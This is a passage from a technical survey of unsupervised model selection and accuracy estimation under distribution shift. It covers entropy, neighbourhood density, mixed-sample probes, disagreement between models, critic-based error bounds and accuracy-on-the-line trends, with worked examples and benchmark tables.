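The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $P$. It is large when the predictions are confident and spread across many classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) divides it by $\sqrt{\min(N,C)\,N}$ so it cannot exceed 1. The nuclear norm began as a training objective, and *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* proposed it as a selection criterion. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* uses it to choose among its own models.

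### Neighbours, altered images and mixtures

A model can have low entropy on target data even when adaptation has badly rearranged its feature space. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which adaptation moves target points onto the wrong source class, and the model then misclassifies many of them with high confidence. The paper's alternative to entropy, soft neighbourhood density (SND), assumes that inputs with similar outputs belong to the same class and that good adaptation keeps them together.

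To compute SND, the user scales each row of $P$ to length 1 and takes the inner product $S_{ij}$ of every pair of different inputs. A softmax turns the similarities into weights, and SND is the average entropy of these weights:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/0.05)}{\sum_{j' \neq i}\exp(S_{ij'}/0.05)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j \neq i} Q_{ij}\log Q_{ij}.$$

The small constant 0.05 makes distant inputs count for almost nothing. A high score means that each input has many near-identical neighbours.

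Consistency under augmentation measures how often a model's predicted class stays the same when the user changes each image slightly, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. This assumes that such changes don't alter the true class and that a good model's decision boundaries are far enough from the data for its predictions to stay the same.

*Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) introduces MixVal, which blends pairs of target images with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A candidate model passes if it predicts the same class for the blend as for the image with the larger weight. Pairs with the same predicted class test whether that class forms a dense group, and pairs with different predicted classes test how wide the boundary between those classes is. The user ranks the candidates separately on the two pass rates and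 picks the one with the best average rank. When Hu and colleagues replaced the blends with ordinary augmentations, the selected models were less accurate.

### Clusters and rank

V-measure compares the predicted classes $\hat{Y}$ with groups $G$ that a clustering algorithm finds in the model's features. It is the harmonic mean of two quantities: how far each group contains only one predicted class, and how far each predicted class stays within one group. This works out as

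$$V = \frac{2\,I(\hat{Y};G)}{H(\hat{Y}) + H(G)},$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one labelling reveals about the other. The assumption is that the true classes form visible clusters in feature space.

RankMe (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many independent directions a matrix effectively uses. It divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get shares $s_k$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_k s_k \log s_k)$. Garrido and colleagues designed it for the features of networks trained without labels, reasoning that a linear classifier can separate more patterns when its inputs have higher rank. They found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advised comparing only runs of the same method, whereas pools of adapted models often mix methods. In some of their tests, Ericsson and colleagues also applied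 RankMe to predictions, for which the score cannot exceed the number of classes.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average confidence, the mean of the model's highest class probability over target inputs, estimates accuracy directly. The estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target, meaning that a fraction $q$ of the predictions made with probability $q$ are correct.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) needs some labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90 percent of source validation examples, the user sets the threshold at the level that 90 percent of those examples exceed. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target inputs above that threshold. ATC can work even when the model is uniformly overconfident, but it assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the source and target data.

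### A collapsed model

Suppose a target has 1,000 images in ten equally common classes. A healthy candidate is right on 70 percent of them. It predicts every class equally often, gives its chosen class probability 0.8 and divides the rest evenly among the others. A collapsed candidate puts every image in the same class with probability 0.99, so it is right on 10 percent. A half-collapsed candidate also gives its chosen class probability 0.99 but spreads its predictions evenly over five classes, so it can be right on at most 50 percent.

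| Score | Better if | Healthy | Half-collapsed | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | low | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average confidence | high | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SND | high | 4.60 | 5.29 | 6.91 |
| Information maximisation | high | 1.36 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| Nuclear norm, scaled | high | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| RankMe of the predictions | high | 9.97 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Entropy, average confidence and SND all rank the collapsed model above the healthy one. SND gives it the highest possible score, because every image has 999 identical neighbours. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest watching the loss on source training data, which a source-free user cannot do. Consistency under augmentation is also at its maximum, since the prediction never changes.

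Information maximisation gives the collapsed model a score of zero because the average prediction is the same as each individual prediction, so the two entropies cancel. But it ranks the half-collapsed model first, because the gain in confidence outweighs the loss of five classes. The nuclear norm and RankMe rank all three models correctly.

V-measure is zero for the collapsed model as long as the features form more than one group, because a constant prediction contains no information about the groups. In MixVal, the collapsed model passes every test on same-class pairs, but it has no pairs with different predicted classes. Its pass rate on such pairs is therefore undefined, which is a sensible reason to discard it.

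ATC's estimate depends on which model the threshold comes from. With a threshold of 0.7 taken from the unadapted model, ATC estimates the collapsed model's accuracy at 100 percent. If the user recalibrates the threshold on the collapsed model's own source predictions, the low source accuracy reveals the collapse.

### Why average confidence overestimates accuracy

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure of average confidence with optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Let the distance between an output $p$ and a label $c$ be the largest difference between $p$ and the vector with 1 in position $c$ and 0 elsewhere, which equals $1 - p_c$. Average confidence in effect gives each input the label the model rates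 most probable, which is also the nearest one. Its error estimate is therefore the lowest that any set of labels could produce.

They also prove a lower bound on the true error. If $q_c$ is the share of inputs that the model puts in class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the true share, then

$$\text{error} \geq d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - \pi_c|.$$

For the collapsed model, $d$ is 0.9, while average confidence implies an error of 0.01. Whenever the implied error is below $d$, average confidence must be too optimistic. The proof doesn't cover every case, since a model that is always right but assigns its predictions a probability of 0.6 has an average confidence well below its accuracy.

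The proposed remedy, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), assigns labels that match the model's outputs as closely as possible while keeping the class proportions of the source data. For the collapsed model, POT must give nine tenths of the images a label to which the model assigns almost no probability, so it estimates 10 percent accuracy. For the healthy model, whose class proportions are already right, POT estimates 80 percent, the same overestimate as average confidence. A second version, TPOT, counts the assigned labels whose distance from the model's output exceeds a threshold set on source validation data.

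Zang and colleagues trained eight radar detectors and tested each on 70 recordings made at other times, as the state of the sea changed. They averaged the estimation error over bands of true error so that the many easy recordings would not dominate. With two classes, the estimates were off by 32.2 points for average confidence, 27.1 for ATC, 3.8 for POT and 2.2 for TPOT. With five classes, they were off by 38.3 points for average confidence and 6.2 for TPOT. The detectors were fixed rather than adapted, and POT assumes that the class proportions stay roughly constant. Zang and colleagues also did not compare against confidence optimal transport, an almost identical earlier score that Deng and colleagues had tested.

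### Unbalanced target classes

Scores that reward varied predictions can be badly misleading when one class dominates the target data. Suppose 91 percent of the images belong to one of ten classes and 1 percent to each of the others. A perfect, fully confident model has an information maximisation score of 0.50. A fully confident model that predicts every class equally often scores 2.30, the maximum, but is right on at most 19 percent of the images. POT would estimate the perfect model's accuracy at 19 percent if the source classes were balanced.

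The wrong model also scores higher on the nuclear norm here, but by a smaller margin. The perfect model scores 0.59 out of 1 because each class contributes in proportion to the square root of its size, which shrinks the difference between common and rare classes.

Deng and colleagues ranked large pools of trained classifiers with twelve scores. The table shows the rank correlation with true performance.

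| Test data | Average confidence | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with strong noise | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17, tumour images | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| iWildCam, animals in 182 unbalanced classes | 0.91 | -0.19 | 0.88 |
| Average over all test data | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Average confidence was nearly useless under strong noise, and information maximisation failed on the unbalanced animal data. The nuclear norm did well on both, but in a separate test with artificially unbalanced versions of ImageNet-C, it became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. These candidates were separately trained networks, so the results may not hold for pools in which some models have collapsed through adaptation.

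Adding a variety term can help or hurt even on the same kind of shift. Hu and colleagues removed some classes from the Office-Home targets and adapted models with SAFN and PADA. Selecting by information maximisation instead of entropy lowered accuracy from 70.1 to 64.7 percent for SAFN but raised it from 55.6 to 59.6 percent for PADA. MixVal, which doesn't assume balanced classes, came within 2.3 points of the oracle for both. A user who knows the approximate class proportions could build them into the score, as POT does with its reference labels.

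### Scores that adaptation has already optimised

Low entropy is evidence of accuracy in an ordinary trained model because only learning the task has lowered it. TENT lowers entropy directly, which weakens that evidence. Larger learning rates and more steps usually lower entropy further, so selecting by entropy tends to favor the most heavily adapted candidate, whether or not its predictions have improved.

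On Office-Home with episodic adaptation, Ericsson and colleagues found that choosing TENT's settings by entropy gave 2.4 percent accuracy, even though the pool included the unadapted model, which reached 57.0 percent. Choosing SHOT's settings by its own information maximisation objective gave 10.8 percent. Part of SHOT's failure may come from scoring one batch at a time, because a small batch cannot represent 65 classes evenly. On CIFAR-10-C, choosing TENT's settings by entropy came within 1.6 points of the oracle, but a user cannot tell from the entropy whether the chosen settings are good.

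It is safer to use a score that differs substantially from the training objective. Average confidence is too similar to an entropy objective, for example, because it rises almost automatically when entropy falls. Hu and colleagues tested MixVal on DMRL, which also trains on blended images, and the model it selected scored only 0.2 points below the oracle on Office-Home. This was a mild test, because the best and worst candidates were only 1.6 points apart.

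### Predicting the result before adapting

Running every method on the target takes a lot of computation. In *MORPHEUS*, Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues (2026) instead predict each method's accuracy from the outputs of the unadapted source model. They pass the target data through this model once and record either the mean entropy of its predictions or five geometric features, such as the distance between the class centres and the classifier's weights. A random forest then uses these measurements to predict the accuracy of each of nine adaptation methods. To train the forest, they measured the accuracy of all nine methods on other corruption types, which required labelled data from some shifted domains.

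On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the unadapted model averaged 54.7 percent accuracy. Selecting by entropy reached 65.1 percent, and selecting by geometric features reached 64.1 percent. Always using SPA, the best single method, gave 65.2 percent. Selecting by entropy matched SPA's accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, presumably because it nearly always chose SPA. Selection could gain little over SPA in this pool, since choosing the best method for each corruption would have averaged only about 65.7 percent.

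The geometric features predicted accuracy better than entropy did, with a typical error of 5.4 points against 8.6, but they led to slightly worse model choices. Data order also limits what can be predicted. Danilowski and colleagues gave one method, DEYO, the same images in five different orders, and some orders made it fail catastrophically. Measurements averaged over the whole target set are the same for every order, so they cannot predict which runs will fail.

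## Disagreement between models as an estimate of error

A candidate that is confidently wrong can do well on most scores computed from its own outputs. Comparing those outputs with a second model's can reveal errors without labels, because when two models predict different classes for the same image, at least one of them must be wrong.

### What a comparison of two models settles

As in the Ben-David bound, $\epsilon_T(f,g)$ is the rate at which models $f$ and $g$ disagree on the target data. For any two models,

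$$|R_T(f) - R_T(g)| \leq \epsilon_T(f,g).$$

When two models agree on an input, both are right or both are wrong, so that input adds equally to their error rates. Any difference between the error rates comes from inputs where the models disagree, so a user who can label only a few inputs should choose them from that group.

The inequality limits how much accuracy a wrong choice can lose. If two candidates disagree on 2 percent of the images, picking the worse one lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. The inequality can also expose bad estimates. Suppose a criterion estimates accuracies of 70 and 60 percent for two candidates that disagree on only 4 percent of the images. Their true accuracies differ by at most 4 points, so at least one estimate is off by 3 points or more.

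A user can't tell from disagreement alone which model is more accurate. Suppose models F and G disagree on 100 of 1,000 images. F is right on 60 of these, G is right on 25, and both are wrong on 15, so F's error rate is 3.5 points lower. If the labels instead made G right on 60 and F right on 25, G's error rate would be 3.5 points lower, but the user would see the same predictions.

The disagreement rate also doesn't count images on which both models give the same wrong label. If F and G are both right on the other 900 images, their error rates are 4 and 7.5 percent. If both give the same wrong label on 300 of those images, their error rates are 34 and 37.5 percent. The disagreement rate is 10 percent in either case. It cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so the average error is at least half the disagreement rate, but disagreement alone sets no upper limit. Shared errors are a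 particular concern with adapted models, because the candidates usually start from the same source model and probably keep many of its mistakes.

### When disagreement equals error

Estimating error from disagreement requires an assumption about how models make mistakes. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, hyperparameters and training images but different random seeds. The rate at which the two networks disagreed on test images was close to their error rate, although it could have been anywhere from zero to twice that rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets.

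Jiang and colleagues prove that if the averaged votes of models drawn from one training procedure are calibrated, the expected disagreement between two such models equals the expected error of one. They call this relation the generalization disagreement equality.

Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of models from the procedure that predict class $k$ for input $x$. Two models drawn independently both predict class $k$ with probability $v_k(x)^2$, so

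$$\text{expected disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k v_k(X)^2.$$

A single model is right when it predicts the true class $Y$, so

$$\text{expected error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k v_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}[Y = k].$$

Calibration means that among all inputs on which class $k$ gets a vote share of $q$, a fraction $q$ belong to class $k$. The average of $\mathbf{1}[Y=k]$ over these inputs is therefore $q$, which is also the value of $v_k$. Replacing the indicator with $v_k(X)$ leaves the average unchanged and turns the second expression into the first.

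With two classes we can check the result by hand. Suppose the votes split 80/20 on every input, and the majority is right on 80 percent of inputs. Two random models disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ percent. A random model is wrong 20 percent of the time where the majority is right and 80 percent of the time where the majority is wrong, so the average error of a single model is also $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32$ percent. The majority vote has a lower error, 20 percent.

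Now suppose the data shift and the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, while the votes still split 80/20. A typical model's error rises to $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 44$ percent. Disagreement depends only on the votes, so it stays at 32 percent.

### How close the equality comes in practice

The table shows results, in percent, from Jiang and colleagues for a small image network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on unshifted images. The calibration error measures how far the vote shares of 100 networks differ from the true class frequencies, and it is a proven upper limit on the difference between error and disagreement.

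| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7 | 30.7 | 9.8 |
| Order of the training images | 33.5 | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 | 4.9 |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 4.4 |

Disagreement was slightly too low when the networks shared their training images, presumably because they also shared some mistakes. The upper limit is loose. In the two-class example after the shift, the calibration error is 40 points, but the actual difference is 12.

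Model selection depends more on whether disagreement rises and falls with error across hyperparameter settings. Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, and found that Kendall's rank correlation between error and disagreement was generally above 0.85. It fell to about 0.6 when they analyzed networks trained with and without data augmentation separately. So part of the high correlation came from the large difference between these two groups, and disagreement ranked similar models less accurately.

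They also tested whether the equality holds under shift on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With pretrained networks, it held approximately except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

### Twins for adapted models

The equality applies to models produced by the same procedure, but a pool of adapted candidates mixes many procedures, so the disagreement between a TENT model and a SHOT model doesn't estimate the error of either. To use the equality properly, the user would need two source models trained with different seeds. The user would adapt both with a candidate's method and settings, then take the disagreement between the two adapted models as the estimate of that candidate's error. This doubles the computation, and a hospital that received only one trained model can't do it. AETTA needs only one source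 model because it uses dropout to make altered copies of it.

Disagreement can underestimate error when models collapse. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and both twins collapse to predicting a single class, so each is wrong on 90 percent of the images. If each twin collapses to a random class, they disagree on 90 percent of the images on average, which matches their true error. If the target data always push the model towards the same class, the twins agree on every image and the estimated error is zero. Twins adapted to the same stream may well collapse to the same class.

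### The calibration objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theory is circular. To know that the equality holds on the target data, the user has to know that the votes are calibrated there. Checking this takes target labels, which the user could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper, though they think calibration is a reasonable assumption when the data have not shifted.

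Kirsch and Gal also show that the condition is close to assuming the conclusion. $1 - \sum_k v_k^2$ is the error predicted for the group of models when its vote shares are treated as the true class probabilities. The equality therefore means that the real error equals the predicted error, which is calibration on average.

The proof also works with a single model if we draw two predictions at random from its output probabilities, and disagreement then becomes another confidence score. A collapsed model that puts 99 percent probability on one class for every image has a predicted error of about 2 percent, whatever its true error. Separately trained networks help because their disagreement can reveal uncertainty that is missing from a single overconfident network's probabilities, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

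To test calibration under shift, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They measured calibration first on the inputs the networks agreed on most, then gradually added inputs with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as disagreement grew, even on unshifted data, and was markedly worse on CINIC-10, so it degraded in the conditions where a user would most want an error estimate.

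More encouragingly, Kirsch and Gal found that as they added contested inputs, the difference between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Calibration does not explain this. An estimate that is too low by a roughly constant amount can still rank models well, although Kirsch and Gal varied the inputs rather than the models.

### Ranking models when calibration fails

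The two-class example shows how ranking can survive poor calibration, and how it can fail. Consider three training procedures on the same shifted data.

| Procedure | Split of the votes | Majority is right (%) | Disagreement (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80/20 | 60 | 32 | 44 |
| Q | 90/10 | 70 | 18 | 34 |
| R | 95/5 | 50 | 9.5 | 50 |

Disagreement greatly underestimates the error for all three. It still correctly ranks Q above P, but it puts R first because models from R nearly always agree, even though half the time they agree on the wrong class.

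*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on real models, testing ten label-free scores on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Its agreement score uses trends across many models, together with labelled source data, rather than estimating error directly from disagreement. For each dataset, the paper computes the rank correlation between the score and true accuracy.

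| Target data | What changed | Rank correlation of the agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.99 |
| RxRx1, cell images | experimental batch | 0.98 |
| ObjectNet | unusual viewpoints | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | artificial corruption | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic style | 0.93 |
| iWildCam, wild animals | camera location | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because a strong model got them wrong | 0.20 |
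| CheXpert, chest X-rays | only women who are ill | -0.53 |
| Camelyon17, tumour images | hospital | -0.64 |

The votes were poorly calibrated on both ImageNet-R and RxRx1. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, yet agreement ranked the models better there. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement can work without calibration, which answers part of Kirsch and Gal's objection. But the theory doesn't explain why ranking works on RxRx1, so users can't use it to predict whether ranking will work on a new target.

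Agreement had a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, slightly more than any other score, compared with 19 for average thresholded confidence. But its failures are serious. On Camelyon17, a user who relied on agreement would have tended to prefer the worse models, and the shift in that dataset, a change of hospital, is one that medical users face.

Shared errors probably explain several of the failures. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people in the training images are women, and the test images show blond men. Yu and colleagues note that models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label the men as not blond. Models that have learned this shortcut agree on the same wrong labels, like those from procedure R. The rank correlation on CelebA was 0.16.

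These models were all trained or fine-tuned separately, and many had different architectures. Candidates adapted from one source model have more in common, so shared errors could be a bigger problem for them.

### A critic that assumes the worst

A more cautious approach asks how bad the error could be. The gap between a candidate's source and target error is itself a difference between two disagreement rates, because error is disagreement with the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as

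$$\Delta(f,g) = \epsilon_T(f,g) - \epsilon_S(f,g).$$

If $y^*$ is the function that gives every input its true label, then

$$R_T(f) = R_S(f) + \Delta(f, y^*).$$

Nobody can compute the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second model, the critic, to agree with the candidate on source data and disagree with it on target data. The critic is a deliberately hostile guess at what the true labels might be. Their assumption is that the critic $c$ achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels do, $\Delta(f,y^*) \leq \Delta(f,c)$. It follows that

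$$R_T(f) \leq R_S(f) + \Delta(f,c).$$

With finite data, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. For $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, this allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}.$$

With a failure probability of 1 percent, the allowance is 10.7 points for 1,000 examples of each kind and 3.4 points for 10,000 of each. The allowance is the same for every candidate tested on the same data, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

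This bound fixes one of the two models, so its added term can differ between candidates, whereas the Ben-David bound takes the worst pair of models in a whole class and so adds the same amount to every candidate. The differences are useful only if the critic is restricted. In the fog example, where 10 percent of source images and 70 percent of target images are foggy, an unrestricted critic could agree with each candidate on every clear image and disagree with it on every foggy one. The discrepancy would then be 60 points for both models, and the user would wrongly pick A, as with the Ben-David bound.

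Suppose instead that a simple critic can disagree with A on at most half of the foggy images and with B on at most 30 percent. The discrepancies are then 30 points for A and 18 for B, and the bounds are 38.5 and 29 percent. The true errors are 29.5 and 17 percent, so both bounds hold, and they now correctly rank B as the more accurate model.

Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to a single linear layer. They freeze the candidate's network and train this layer on either its features or its logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. They repeat the training from several starting points, keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data, and compute the bound. They argue that the true labelling rule is probably fairly simple and was not chosen to make the candidate perform badly. If no simple rule that fits the source data would give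 the candidate a high target error, then a high error would require a very complicated true rule, which is less likely than a low error.

### Safe bounds and accurate estimates

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on eleven image datasets. Some of the models had batch-normalisation layers adapted to the target data. The table excludes models trained adversarially to align source and target features. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

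| Method | Estimation error (points) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100 |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99 |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76 |

Thresholded confidence was closer to the true error on average, but it underestimated it in 70 percent of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that such estimates became more optimistic as the true error grew. The critic's bound almost always held but was about 15 points too pessimistic.

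They predicted that the bound would fail more often for models trained with DANN and CDAN. These methods train a network so that a classifier cannot tell source features from target features. A critic that agrees with the candidate on source inputs and disagrees on target inputs would let that classifier separate the two, so the training suppresses any large discrepancy. The true gap between source and target error may not shrink, however, and the bound's coverage on these models fell to 75 percent. In the extreme case from the section on reweighting, where foggy dogs get the features of clear wolves and foggy wolves get those of clear dogs, the critic finds no discrepancy, so the bound is no higher than the source error plus the sampling allowance.

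Test-time methods that pull target features towards source features could cause the same problem. Collapse is less of a threat, because a model that has also collapsed on source images has a high source error, which the bound includes.

### Making the critic less hostile, or more

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the critic is more pessimistic than necessary. Where source and target data overlap, training rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the candidate on similar inputs. *ODD* trains a domain classifier, as DEV does, and multiplies each target input's disagreement term by the predicted probability that the input is from the target, so disagreement on inputs that look like source data adds little to the critic's training objective. With critics on logits, the average estimation error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, and coverage fell from 99 to 93 percent.

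Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the critic often disagreed too little. Gradient descent can't directly maximise a count of disagreements because the count changes in jumps, so researchers use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, given unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, a critic that approaches the surrogate's optimum also approaches the largest true discrepancy.

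In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues proved that the loss from Rosenfeld and Garg and a similar one from Ginsberg and colleagues are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. A critic increases the discrepancy by disagreeing with the candidate on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. But with ten classes, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss still agrees with the candidate on inputs that are between 0.56 and 1 times as common in the source as in the target. The resulting discrepancy is too small, so the bound may be too low.

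Their replacement loss on target inputs is $-\log(1 - \sigma_y)$, where $\sigma_y$ is the critic's probability for the class that the candidate predicted. The loss is small when the critic assigns that class a low probability, and it does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

Marchant and colleagues also present a proof that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the proof has a gap when there are more than two. With three classes and an input 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source, the combined loss is lowest when the critic gives the candidate's class a probability of 0.4. If the critic splits the remaining 0.6 evenly between the other two classes, the candidate's class still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the candidate when it should disagree. The proof covers only agreeing critics that give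 the candidate's class a probability above one half, which includes every agreeing critic when there are two classes but not when there are three.

The new loss still worked better in practice. It gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of model and shift. Among models trained with DANN or CDAN, the bound failed 6 times with the new loss and 13 times with the old one.

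The figures below are percentages from a separate set of tests on models trained only on source data. Marchant and colleagues ran each case once and warn against reading much into single rows.

| Source and target | Actual error | Bound, earlier loss | Bound, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 9.3 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to strongly pixelated images | 32.0 | 47.9 | 76.9 |
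| CIFAR-100 to mild motion blur | 35.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Satellite images to later years | 41.5 | 71.2 | 88.3 |
| Entity13, 13 broad classes with new subtypes | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| Office-Home, product pictures to photographs | 24.6 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Office-Home, product pictures to clip art | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |

On Entity13, the bound from the replacement loss was lower than the actual error, so the critic's discrepancy was smaller than the true one, and the central assumption failed even with the better loss. On both Office-Home shifts the bound was 100 percent, which is valid for any model and so does not distinguish a shift on which the model gets a quarter of the images wrong from one on which it gets more than 60 percent wrong.

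### Why a valid bound can pick the wrong model

A valid bound equals the candidate's true target error plus some slack. As with the gap between source and target error, slack that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking, however large it is, but unequal slack can reverse it. Suppose one candidate has an error of 20 percent and a bound of 60 percent, and another has an error of 35 percent and a bound of 50 percent. Both bounds hold, but a user who picks the lower bound gets the second candidate, whose error is 15 points higher.

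Adaptation could easily make the slack unequal. A method that aligns features leaves the critic less room to disagree, which lowers the bound even if the predictions haven't improved. Rosenfeld and Garg report coverage and estimation error pooled over many shifts, which doesn't show how well the bound ranks candidates on one target. They chose hyperparameters for their own adapted models by accuracy on held-out source data.

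The bound is more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. In the last example, the user knows that the second candidate is wrong no more than half the time, provided the assumption about the critic holds. A hospital that can tolerate 10 percent error could reject any candidate whose bound is above 10 percent and rank the rest by another criterion, though with bounds this loose it might have no candidates left. If the data arrived as a stream, the hospital would also have to train a new critic whenever a candidate changed substantially.

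## Linear trends linking source and target performance

In the fog example, source validation picks the wrong model because one candidate loses far more accuracy than the other from source to target. On many real datasets, the loss is more regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models and found that the points often fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line.

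If the candidates lie on such a line, the one with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy, so plain source validation works. The user still has to find out without target labels whether the line exists for a given target, and agreement between models can help.

### Accuracy on a probit scale

Miller and colleagues plotted source and target accuracy on a probit scale, which made the points fit a line more closely. The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It maps an accuracy of 50 percent to 0, 84.1 percent to 1, 97.7 percent to 2 and 99.9 percent to 3. This stretches the range near 100 percent, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors.

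Write $A_S(f)$ and $A_T(f)$ for a model's accuracy on source and target data. With slope $m$ and intercept $b$, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T(f)) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S(f)) + b.$$

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of variation in the (transformed) target accuracies that the line accounts for. It was above 0.99 for newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.99 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. Changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of training data only moved a model along the line. Even logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks.

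Some shifts had no such line. On Camelyon17, where the target images come from a new hospital, models with 95 percent source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44.

### A case where the line is exact

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of data from two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Source inputs of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, and changes nothing else.

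A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so it is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. On source data this quantity is normal with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. The classifier's source accuracy is therefore

$$A_S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right).$$

On target data the mean is $\alpha\,\theta^\top\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\gamma\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$, which multiplies the fraction by $\alpha/\gamma$. Applying the probit transform to both accuracies gives

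$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S).$$

Every linear classifier lies on this line, whatever its $\theta$. If the means shrink to 60 percent of their size and the spread grows by 20 percent, the slope is $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. A classifier with 97.7 percent source accuracy then has 84.1 percent target accuracy, and one with 84.1 percent source accuracy has 69.1 percent target accuracy.

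The linear trend fails when the covariance changes shape. Suppose the inputs have two independent features. The first has class means of $\pm 1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has class means of $\pm 3$ and a standard deviation of 2. One model uses only the first feature and another uses only the second.

| Data | Accuracy using feature 1 (%) | Accuracy using feature 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
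| Source | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| Target, with noise of variance 1 added to each feature | 81.4 | 91.0 |
| Target, with noise that doubles each feature's variance | 92.1 | 85.6 |

Adding equal noise to each feature hurts the model that relies on the lower-variance feature much more, which reverses the ranking. If the noise is proportional to each feature's variance, it preserves the shape of the covariance and the ranking doesn't change. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they replaced ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

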